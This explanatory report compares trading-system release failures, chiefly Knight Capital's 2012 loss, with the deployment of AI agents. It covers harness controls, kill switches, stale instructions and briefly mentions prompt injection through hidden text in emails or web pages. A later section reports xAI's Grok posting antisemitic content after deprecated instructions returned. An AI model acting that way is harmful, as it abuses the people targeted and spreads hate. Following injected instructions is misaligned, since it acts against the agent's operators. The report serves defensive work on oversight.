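# Deploying AI agents safely: lessons from trading-system release failures

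## How trading systems and AI agents act without a human at each step

An automated trading system is software that sends orders to buy and sell securities to an exchange without a person approving each order. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to choose and carry out a series of actions with little human input, such as issuing refunds, editing a database or placing trades. Both can act on a company's behalf, and the company often learns only afterwards what they did. Trading firms have worked this way for more than two decades, and some of their worst losses followed the release of new software. In one such case, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. Regulators and firms then wrote down what had gone wrong and which controls would have helped. Companies that release AI agents have much less experience,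 and how much they can borrow from trading depends on how similar the two kinds of system are.

### From a customer's order to a binding trade

Suppose a customer asks an online broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker's systems check the request and pass it to an order router, software that splits the customer's order (the parent order) into smaller ones (child orders) and sends them to exchanges. One exchange may not have 1,000 shares on offer at a good price, so the router might send a child order for 600 shares to one exchange and another for 400 to a second exchange. Knight Capital's router did this job and handled roughly one percent or more of all trading in listed US shares, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which sets out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings against the firm.

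At the exchange, a program called the matching engine pairs each child order with a seller. The exchange then reports the execution to the broker. Something on the broker's side has to use these reports to add up the executed shares and stop the router at 1,000.

Each execution changes a position, the quantity of a security that a firm or customer holds. In a long position, the holder owns the shares. In a short position, the holder has sold shares it does not own and must obtain them for delivery. If the router miscounts its purchases and buys 101,000 shares, the customer owes for only 1,000, and the broker is left with an unintended long position of 100,000 shares.

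A broker can cancel an order while it waits at the exchange. Once a buy order is matched, the seller expects payment, and a clearinghouse settles the trade. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) explains that brokers belonging to the clearinghouse are financially responsible for their own trades and their customers'. Exchanges can choose to invalidate some erroneous trades. Otherwise, the broker can only reverse the trade by making an opposite one at the market price. Suppose a router buys 100,000 surplus shares by mistake, at an average of $20.10 because its own buying pushed the price up. If the broker sells them at $19.90, the mistake costs $20,000 in a single stock.

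People used to handle each of these steps. Until about the early 2000s, customers telephoned most orders for exchange-traded instruments in the US, and clerks wrote them down and passed them on. Anyone who handled an order could notice that a price or quantity looked wrong. Automation made the process faster but removed these checks. The Chicago Fed researchers, who interviewed more than 30 people across the industry, wanted to replace those checks with automated controls at every step and have humans oversee the whole process.

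### From an instruction to a tool call

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as a model working in a loop. The model plans, takes a step, looks at the result, and continues until it finishes or needs a person. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools and executes its actions.

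Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived broken. The harness combines the system prompt (the company's standing instructions, including its refund policy), the customer's message and a description of each available tool into one text, and runs the model on it. The model may output a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in details such as the number of the order to look up. If the output is a call to look up the order, the harness runs the look-up, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The next output might be a request to refund £40. The harness sends that request to the payment provider with the shop's credentials, and the provider refunds the customer.

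The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. For example, if the model writes a command to delete database records, the harness runs it, and the records are lost unless someone kept a copy. The harness is therefore a natural place to check actions before they run, much as the router is the last component an order passes through before it reaches the exchange.

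An agent's instructions differ from its action authority, which is the set of real-world actions it is technically able to carry out. If a system prompt forbids refunds above £100, but the shop's credentials allow refunds of any size and no code in the harness checks the amount, the agent still has the authority to refund £10,000. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) makes the related point that tools define what an agent can do, and shows how easily one tool can substitute for another. ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a tool that runs code with the right access token, so removing the Drive tool still leaves the other two routes open.

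Mistakes can also compound inside the loop. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor error early in a task can cascade into high-impact actions. For example, an agent that looks up the wrong order may pay the wrong person even if it follows the refund policy correctly.

### What counts as a release

A release puts a changed version of a system into live use. At a trading firm, the change consists of code and configuration, which includes price limits, lists of exchanges, and flags (settings or message fields that switch a software function on or off). A few firms told the Chicago Fed researchers that they made new strategies by tweaking old code and had them in production within minutes. One firm fixed the faulty code behind a runaway algorithm, but the fix introduced a bug that caused a second runaway.

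For an agent, more kinds of change belong in the release. A new model version, an edited system prompt or a reworded tool definition can alter every choice the agent makes, even when the company's own code stays the same. Tool definitions matter because the model relies on their wording to pick a tool. New credentials widen or narrow the agent's authority without visibly changing the agent. The degree of supervision is also a setting. Stein notes that users can configure a coding agent such as Claude Code to take many steps from a single prompt.

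Regulators have begun to expect firms to record some of these parts. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, describes how firms should monitor generative AI. According to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), firms should log prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when.

Memory is harder to pin to a version. An agent that saves notes from one task and uses them in the next can behave differently on Friday than on Monday, even if nobody released a change. An outside company that runs one of the agent's tools can also change the tool on its own schedule.

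### Four ways a release fails

A stale code path is code, instructions or settings that are no longer meant to be used but can still take effect. In a trading system, it might be an old order-handling function that remains on the server. In an agent, it might be last year's refund policy, still in memory, or a tool that the company stopped using but never removed.

A partial rollout is a release that unintentionally leaves some servers or users on a different version. A staged rollout does this on purpose, reaching a small share of servers or users first. An agent can be partially released in more ways than a router can. For example, its new system prompt may refer to a tool that some copies of the harness do not yet have.

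Without a kill switch, operators have no single control that stops all further activity at once. In trading, a kill switch also cancels unexecuted orders. A kill switch for an AI agent would have to cancel queued actions and stop any other agents to which the agent has delegated work.

A pre-trade control is a check that can reject an order before it reaches the market. The equivalent for an AI agent is a pre-action control, which can reject a tool call before it leaves the harness. A system without such a check has no limits before action. A screen that displays positions after the trades have happened does not count, because it cannot reject an order.

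The SEC found a stale code path, a partial rollout, missing limits and no kill switch at Knight. The first two can start an error, and the last two can let it grow. In the Chicago Fed interviews, two of the four clearing brokers, two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms (which trade with their own money) and every exchange had experienced at least one runaway algorithm.

### Where agents resemble trading systems and where they do not

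Trading systems and AI agents are most plainly alike in acting with delegated authority. A router's trade binds the broker, and an agent's refund spends the shop's money, whether or not anyone at the company would have approved it. Both can also repeat a fault on every order or request that triggers it. Stein points out that many agents run on the same underlying models, so one problematic update could cause failures in all of them at once.

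AI agents are mostly slower than trading systems. Some exchanges report trades back within microseconds, whereas *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined survey responses on 86 agent systems in live or pilot use and found that 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. A person may therefore have time to step in with an agent, but not between a trading system's child orders. However, a company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and each may work unattended for some time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of work in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

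The differences between trading systems and AI agents are larger than the similarities. An order router can do little except send, change and cancel orders, whereas an agent with a browser or the ability to run code can do almost anything a person could do at the same computer. Nobody can list all of those actions in advance and write a rule for each. A router also receives orders with fixed fields for the stock, quantity and price, while an agent works from ordinary language, which can be ambiguous and can come from the wrong person. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping the agent will follow them.

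An agent can also make different tool calls in response to the same request, so one successful test is weaker evidence than it would be for a router. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* observes that agents may lack the predictability that supervision normally assumes, and that unlike human employees they have no tacit knowledge. Clerks used that knowledge to notice when an order looked odd.

The last difference is that agents' actions lack the common unit that trades have. It receives less attention, and it may be the most awkward for anyone who wants to copy trading's controls. A trading firm can add up its positions in dollars and stop at a total, but there is no such sum for one deleted table, three refunds and an email to the wrong client. Researchers have used substitutes. Stein ranks tools from 0 to 100 by how consequential decisions are in the occupation a tool supports. Anthropic had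 Claude rate the risk of actions from 1 to 10, but such a score is far from a measure of money. Autonomous cryptocurrency trades averaged 2.2, below the 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications and the 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records. These ratings are useful for sorting actions, but their sum would mean very little, so they are a poor basis for an aggregate limit, which caps the combined size of many actions.

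### How much authority agents already hold

Most agents work in software development. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026 through the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting models to outside systems. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Over the same period, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Downloads are only a proxy for use, since a downloaded tool may sit idle.

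Anthropic studied a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades in the sample were real or simulated. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

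In a survey of people who deal with IT incidents, covered by Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026), 30.5% of respondents preferred an agent that raises the alarm and leaves a human to decide on a rollback or repair. Only 8.5% preferred an agent that handles the whole incident, with human review afterwards.

In finance, professional firms have moved more slowly than the public. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech in June, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and that consumers' agents mostly recommended purchases which humans then made. Some brokerage firms are looking at agents that generate strategies and execute orders, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) identified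 80 studies of systems that produce tradable actions and are evaluated on the results, though much of that evaluation uses historical or simulated markets. A release failure does its damage when orders are executed, but only 47 of the 80 studies reported how their orders would be executed.

Retail customers can now let AI agents trade for them. *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (The News International, 2026) reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, began in June 2026 to let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from users' accounts within limits that the users set, and that the German broker Scalable Capital later opened its platform to AI assistants. In late September, the US broker Robinhood offered trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes customers giving orders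 in plain English, including standing instructions to trade overnight. The agent has its own account, and customers can cap how much it trades at a time and choose whether to approve each trade beforehand.

More than 150,000 Robinhood customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. If all of those transactions came from these accounts, each account averaged about 200 a day, far more than most owners would want to approve one by one.

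FINRA, by contrast, suggests that brokerage firms keep AI agents out of trading and payment systems altogether. Its other suggested practices for agents include detailed logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI of some kind, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

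## Knight Capital's 45 minutes on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an experienced automated trader. It accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012, and it had run SMARS, its order-routing program, since 2003 or earlier. The fullest account of how SMARS failed comes from the SEC, which published its findings in October 2013. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. Press reports and the recollections of people who worked at Knight supply some of the details missing from the SEC's account, and in places they contradict it.

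### A retired function that could still run

SMARS once had a function called Power Peg. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a blog account whose author heard parts of the story second- or third-hand from insiders, describes it as a tool for market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell a stock throughout the day. If that account is right, a Power Peg order stayed open at a fixed price, and whenever someone traded against it, SMARS sent another at the same price. SMARS stopped sending orders only when a running count of shares reached a preset total.

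Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where a flag on an incoming order could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function earlier in the SMARS code sequence so that another application could use it. According to the SEC, the move inadvertently disabled the count inside Power Peg, and Knight did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The blog account also says that Power Peg's automated tests failed during the change and that engineers deleted them because nobody used the function any more, but the SEC made no such finding.

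The fault did no harm for seven years because no order activated Power Peg. On 3 July 2012, the SEC approved the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, which offered small investors better prices and was due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. It intended this code to replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's flag to switch the new code on. According to the blog account, Knight reused the flag because the order message had no spare bits for a new one.

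A "yes" in the flag now had two meanings, depending on which code a server was running. A server that missed the update would run Power Peg on the new orders instead of rejecting them or reporting an error that stopped them. A new flag would probably have been safer, because the old code would not have linked it to any function.

### One server out of eight

Knight began installing the new code on its eight SMARS servers on 27 July, a few at a time over successive days. A technician failed to copy it to one of them, so Power Peg stayed on that server. No second technician checked the work, and nobody at Knight realised Power Peg was still there. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for deploying code, but the SEC found none for SMARS.

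Installing the code in stages gave little protection, because the programme that would use it did not start until 1 August, after Knight had finished installing it. *The Knight Capital Disaster* mentions three days without errors and a successful test of the new order type on one live server. That server had the new code, so the test could not reveal that another server still had the old code.

The same account gives the number of servers as ten instead of eight and attributes the failure to a script that reported success even though it could not connect to one server, which was down for maintenance. The SEC's version deserves more weight because it rests on a formal investigation. Still, the script story suggests a possible weakness in the SEC's proposed remedy, a "simple double-check" of the deployment. A second technician who read only the script's success message would have approved the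 release. To catch the fault, the technician would have had to check the code on each server.

People can disagree about how much blame the copying mistake deserves. Varma's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (2013) ranks the untested change of 2005 as the biggest failure and the missing second check in 2012 as perhaps the least serious. There is a good case for this ranking, because technicians will sometimes miss a server, and if the count had still worked, the eighth server would have mishandled some orders and then stopped at the right total. But if Knight had deleted the Power Peg code in 2003, it would not have needed to test it in 2005.

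### Ninety-seven emails before the market opened

On the morning of 1 August, customers sent Knight orders for the new programme and marked them for trading before the 9:30 opening. SMARS processed the orders, and at about 8:01 another internal system began emailing a group of staff. By 9:30 it had sent 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled".

These emails nearly identified the fault, because they mentioned a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier and believed it had just deleted. Staff had 89 minutes to investigate before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

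Knight did not treat the emails as alerts, so its staff could have dealt with every alert promptly and still missed them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the emails "automated alerts" and concludes that firms need discipline in sorting through their alerts, which does not quite fit what happened. The SEC suggested that Knight should have made the messages part of its monitoring, which is closer to the problem. For a release, that means deciding beforehand which messages should make someone stop and look.

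### Why the eighth server kept sending orders

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg.

If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought them in child orders of 100, the original Power Peg would have sent one child order at a time. After each execution report from the exchange, it would have added 100 to its count and compared the count with 1,000. It would have stopped after the tenth execution, when the count reached 1,000.

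The SEC did not publish the code, but it explained the effect of the 2005 change. Because Knight had moved the counting function, the eighth server sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. In the example, the count would no longer rise as the executions came in, so the server would keep sending orders after the tenth execution until someone intervened.

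Another part of Knight's order-handling system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS, where it would have stopped the router.

Two weeks after the event, Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the old software had multiplied trades by one thousand. The SEC described a worse fault, in which Power Peg had no stopping point and the size of the error depended on how long it ran.

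### How 212 orders became a $460 million loss

Power Peg processed 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes. SMARS obtained over 4 million executions from these orders in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Each parent order produced an average of about 18,900 executions and 1.9 million shares. There were roughly 1,500 executions a second, averaging about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would have caught few of them.

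The SEC (2013) mentioned more than 4 million orders in its press release, but in its formal findings it gave 4 million as the number of executions and said only that SMARS sent "millions" of orders. The number of orders was probably higher than the number of executions, since some orders go unfilled.

Knight ended up with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its loss of more than $460 million averages about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes. This average is slightly misleading because Knight did not know its loss when the orders stopped. According to *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012), the losses seem to have arisen when Knight sold overvalued shares back into the market.

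Knight's own orders had distorted the prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) found that the stocks in which Knight built large long positions rose by about 4% during the episode, and those in which it built large short positions fell by about as much. Prices took a day to return to normal. Knight had therefore bought at raised prices and sold at lowered ones, and whoever took over the positions would want to be paid for the risk. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares at a discount, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. The final loss was about 7% of the combined positions.

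Published figures for the loss differ because Knight revised them. It first announced a loss of $440 million, then reported trading losses of $457.6 million in its third-quarter results. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* gives the total cost as $461.1 million.

Even the first figure exceeded the firm's revenue for the previous quarter, which was $289 million. In a filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight told investors there was "substantial doubt" about its ability to stay in business. On 6 August it raised $400 million by selling preferred stock that investors could convert into about 73% of the company. Knight also stated in the filing that its brokerage subsidiaries had met their capital requirements at all times, but the SEC later referred to "significant net capital problems".

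Other investors who traded the same stocks that morning paid or received distorted prices, which helped some and hurt others. Many of Knight's unintended orders were short sales, and the firm broke the rules on these because it had not arranged to borrow the shares or marked the orders correctly. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said that recently introduced circuit breakers, which paused trading in individual stocks after large price moves, had helped limit the damage, according to CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012).

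### Limits that could not stop an order

Knight had controls against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that executed some customer orders internally. All of these came before SMARS, the component that sent orders to the exchanges. The 212 parent orders were genuine customer orders, so there was no reason for an earlier check to reject them. The fault arose in SMARS, after the last check.

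The SEC criticised Knight for having no adequate control on the output of its order router, SMARS, "such as a control to compare orders leaving SMARS with those that entered ...". For a parent order of 1,000 shares, such a control would block any child order that would bring the shares already bought plus those still on order above 1,000. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router itself behaved abnormally.

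Varma considers this demand unreasonable because code that runs only when other code calls it would not normally repeat the earlier checks, and it would be absurd for every routine in a program to ask for the customer's password again. The analogy is weak because a password stays the same from one routine to the next, whereas SMARS turned one quantity into many smaller ones. The error occurred in that step, so no check on the incoming order could have detected it. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC unit that investigated Knight, said in the SEC's press release that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

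SMARS did have one price control, which prevented a parent order and its child orders from trading at a price more than 9.5% worse than the best quote when SMARS received the parent order. That limit was loose enough to allow bad trades. The control also did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212 parent orders.

Surplus trades went into an internal account called the 33 Account, which temporarily held, among other things, executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer's order. Knight had given the account a gross position limit of $2 million, but no automated control on the firm's overall exposure covered the account. The positions Knight accumulated that morning came to more than 3,300 times the limit. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have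 stopped the router almost at once. Even at a tenth of that rate, the account would have reached $2 million in about eight seconds.

One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much money, so the firm was capable of building such a control. It had no equivalent for the firm as a whole. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders still waiting at an exchange.

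Knight was left relying on people to watch PMON, its main risk monitor, which displayed positions after the trades had happened and had no connection to the systems that sent orders. PMON generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not show the limits, so viewers had to remember them. It ran late and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy, and trading was very heavy that morning. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account at the opening, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these had come from. Knight's earlier compliance reviews had not considered what a malfunction inside SMARS might do.

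### Searching for the fault while it ran

The problem was visible from outside the firm within minutes. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that total trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its average for the previous seven days in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. The gap peaked at 9:58, when volume was six times greater than average, and had almost disappeared by 10:15. Because the surge took time to build, stopping the router in the first ten minutes would probably have reduced the unwanted trades by a larger proportion than it reduced the router's running time.

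Exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to locate the problem, and Bloomberg News reported that staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause. The cause was hard to recognise because the decisive mistake was seven years old. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a study of software development with coding agents, uses Knight as an example of this difficulty because people had to examine the code and the state of the servers that the new program had inherited to understand the failure.

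Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the exchanges without understanding the fault, and investigated afterwards. But the SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to incidents. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find and repair the fault while SMARS was still trading. Without a rule for when to disconnect, whoever made that decision would have had to justify interrupting Knight's business on very little information.

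One of the team's attempted fixes made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which returned those servers to a version that contained Power Peg. The new software was an obvious suspect, and rolling back is a common response when trouble follows a release.

The release had changed both the code on the servers and the meaning of the flag on incoming orders, but the rollback reversed only the code. Orders for the new programme still arrived with the flag set to "yes", and the seven rolled-back servers now started Power Peg in response, as the eighth already did. Before the rollback, only orders sent to the eighth server had gone wrong. The SEC did not say when the rollback took place, so its share of the loss is unknown.

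*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* nevertheless lists automated rollback among the controls that would have addressed Knight's failure. An automated rollback triggered by the surge in orders would have done what Knight's staff did, but sooner. It would have helped only if it had also changed the flag on incoming orders, or if someone had first confirmed that the old version could handle those orders safely.

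Accounts differ on who finally stopped the orders. The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending them. According to the blog account, Knight used a kill switch at 10:15, whereas the Wall Street Journal reported that the exchange decided to shut the firm off after calling several times. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that they were baffled, because in their experience an executive could halt trading with a simple command. Knight lacked either such a command or a rule for when to use it.

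### Where one control could have changed the outcome

The SEC stated that three controls could have exposed the fault in time: a retest of Power Peg in 2005, a double-check of the deployment, and monitoring that included the emails. Elsewhere it found that a control was missing or that an action did harm, but did not estimate how much a better control or action would have helped. The estimates in the last column are inferences from the SEC's findings and the average rates above.

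| When | What happened at Knight | What the SEC found | Inference about one control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight retired Power Peg but left the code on live servers. | Knight did not guard against accidental activation. | **Deleting the code** would have prevented the loss, because the flag would have had nothing to start. |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counting function. | A required retest could have revealed that the count no longer worked. | **A retest** would have prevented the runaway if Knight had then repaired or deleted Power Peg. |
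| July 2012 | Knight reused Power Peg's flag. | The SEC described the reuse but did not assess an alternative. | **A new flag** would probably have prevented the loss, because the old code would not have linked it to Power Peg. |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed one of eight servers. | A simple double-check could have averted the event. | **An automatic comparison** of the code on all eight servers would have found the gap without relying on a second person's care. |
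| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 | Staff received 97 emails about Power Peg. | Including the emails in monitoring could have prevented the event. | **An alert** on the first email would have left 89 minutes to hold back the new orders. |
| From 9:30 | The eighth server sent child orders without counting executions. | Knight had no adequate check on what left the router. | **Comparing output with input** would have limited each parent order to roughly its intended size, leaving little or no loss. |
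| Seconds after 9:30 | The 33 Account passed its $2 million limit. | SMARS kept sending orders because no firm-wide threshold covered the account. | **An enforced limit** would have stopped the router within seconds, with positions in the millions of dollars instead of billions. |
| About 9:35 | The exchange called Knight, and staff began looking for the cause. | Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. | **Disconnecting by 9:40** would have avoided more than three-quarters of the unwanted trades, even at a constant rate. |
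| Before 10:15 | Staff removed the new code from seven servers. | This worsened the problem. | **Clearing the flag on incoming orders first** would have kept the fault from spreading, but Power Peg would have gone on working through the orders it already had. |

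## Removing old code, instructions and permissions before a release

Software that has run for years contains parts that nobody needs any more. Removing them takes work and brings no visible benefit, so firms often leave them in place. An unused function becomes dangerous in three steps. First, it stays callable, so some message or setting can still start it. Then engineers change the code around it, and it no longer works as it did when last tested. Finally, a new event calls it. At Knight Capital this took nine years, from the retirement of Power Peg in 2003 to the orders of 1 August 2012. In that time, the people who understood the function may well have left.

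### Why disabling is weaker than deleting

The aviation software standard DO-178B distinguishes "dead" code, which cannot run in the configuration in use, from "deactivated" code, which nobody intends to run or which runs only in certain configurations (quoted in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23, 2010). Knight treated its Power Peg code as dead, although it was only deactivated and could still run.

Automated tools can find code that no path reaches, as NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* points out. They would have helped less with Power Peg, because a path to it existed and only a person could have known that nobody wanted it. A tool that records which code runs would have been more useful. A companion page, NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software*, also counts unused configuration as dormant code. Text and settings direct much of what an AI agent does, so many of its stale code paths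 will be unused configuration.

A function disabled by a flag is safe only while everyone who might set the flag knows what the flag does. Deleting the function removes the risk that someone will enable it by mistake.

Telling the model in the system prompt not to use a tool is the weakest way to disable it, because the harness will still run the call if the model makes one. Removing the tool's description from the model's input is better, but the model may find the tool's name in its saved notes or earlier in a conversation and still try to call it. The tool is fully disabled only when the harness rejects calls to it and the credential behind it no longer works.

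Reusing a flag or a name is dangerous because old and new software then interpret the same message differently. Protocol Buffers, a format that programs use to exchange structured data, identifies each field in a message by a number. Its *Proto Best Practices* guide tells developers never to reuse a deleted field's number, even if they think nobody uses the field. The sender and receiver never update at exactly the same time, either may later return to an earlier version, and old messages can remain in logs.

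The format cannot detect when one program writes a field under one definition and another reads it under a different one. According to the project's *Language Guide (proto 3)*, this mismatch causes an error at best and can corrupt data or leak personal information. A developer can prevent it with one line of code that marks the old field number as reserved, so that nobody reuses it by accident.

### Code that never runs is never tested

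On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had an outage that began when its staff tried to disable an internal testing tool. They followed the standard procedure and used a kill switch built for misbehaving rules. They had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read results that did not exist because the rule had not run, and returned errors. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The bug had been in the code for many years, according to Cloudflare (2025).

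New code can also be dormant. In June 2025 a Google Cloud outage disrupted services such as Spotify and Discord for several hours. Google had added the faulty code the month before and released it region by region without trouble. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the code would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. When one arrived, it contained blank fields that the code could not handle, and the system crashed repeatedly.

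In both cases, the software had run for some time without showing the fault, but that was weak evidence of safety because the faulty lines had not run. The SEC criticised Knight for having no written protocol on unused code, such as a requirement to test it after someone had accessed it. Varma goes further in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* and would require testing any code left in a system, even if nobody uses it. That rule is sound, but somebody has to maintain tests for functions with no users, so deleting most old code is less work.

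### Grok's sixteen hours in July 2025

Old instructions can return in the same way as old code. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users of the social network X tag it in a post. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted stereotypes about people with Jewish surnames. According to a letter to Musk from sixteen members of Congress, it repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025).

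xAI blamed instructions that it had meant to stop using. Its statement, reposted as *groks instructies* (2025), gives the time of the change as about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated code "upstream" of the bot. The update unexpectedly added eleven deprecated instructions to those Grok was already following. Some were harmless, such as an instruction to reply in the language of the post.

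Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. They searched for the cause with ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour persisted. They identified three lines: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post, and that it should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had made Grok go along with extremist posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

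xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update and at least three hours after staff first saw the problem. It then deleted the instructions and tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had triggered the posts. It also added monitoring and pre-release checks. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company restructured the whole system and undertook to publish the new system prompt. The account resumed posting as xAI issued its explanation on 12 July, as Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

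A line that xAI had added to Grok's system prompt over the previous weekend was already a rival explanation. It told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line on the day of the incident, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The Verge noted that the lines xAI blamed were separate from the ones added publicly. Both sets were probably in place on 8 July, so we cannot separate their effects by timing alone. The date of the blamed lines is also uncertain, because TIME's *Elon Musk's AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok's 'Horrific' Antisemitic Posts* (2025) attributes them to an update on 4 July.

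Before xAI gave its explanation, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *No, Grok, No* that the line from that weekend could not have caused this alone, and would not have caused it in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He thought fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) was the more likely cause.

Musk blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. But on 12 July, when xAI described the fault as independent of the language model, he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt without success and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025).

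The Decoder article *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse. It attributes the episode to Musk's wish to build his own politics into Grok, and notes that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they had empirical support.

The best evidence for xAI's account is that Grok's private chat did not behave this way, according to all the reports Mowshowitz had seen. A fault in a shared model would probably have appeared in both places. However, the public bot could still have been fine-tuned separately, and xAI's statement gave the conclusions of its ablations without the data. The old lines probably contributed, but outsiders cannot tell whether they would have been enough to cause the behavior without the weekend's change or with a different model.

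*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that in May 2025, after an unauthorised edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. If xAI's account of the July failure is right, this safeguard would not have caught the change, because upstream code added text to the prompt without anyone editing it. xAI also described extensive tests of new models and of the complete bot, but did not explain whether the upstream update had gone through them. Comparing the full text that reached the model before and after the update would have revealed the eleven extra instructions.

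### An inventory for an agent

Before a release, the team that runs an agent needs a list of everything that can direct the agent or act on its behalf. The team should build this list from the live system as far as possible, using sources such as the harness's logs and the payment provider's record of active keys. A list written from memory will leave out whatever people have forgotten.

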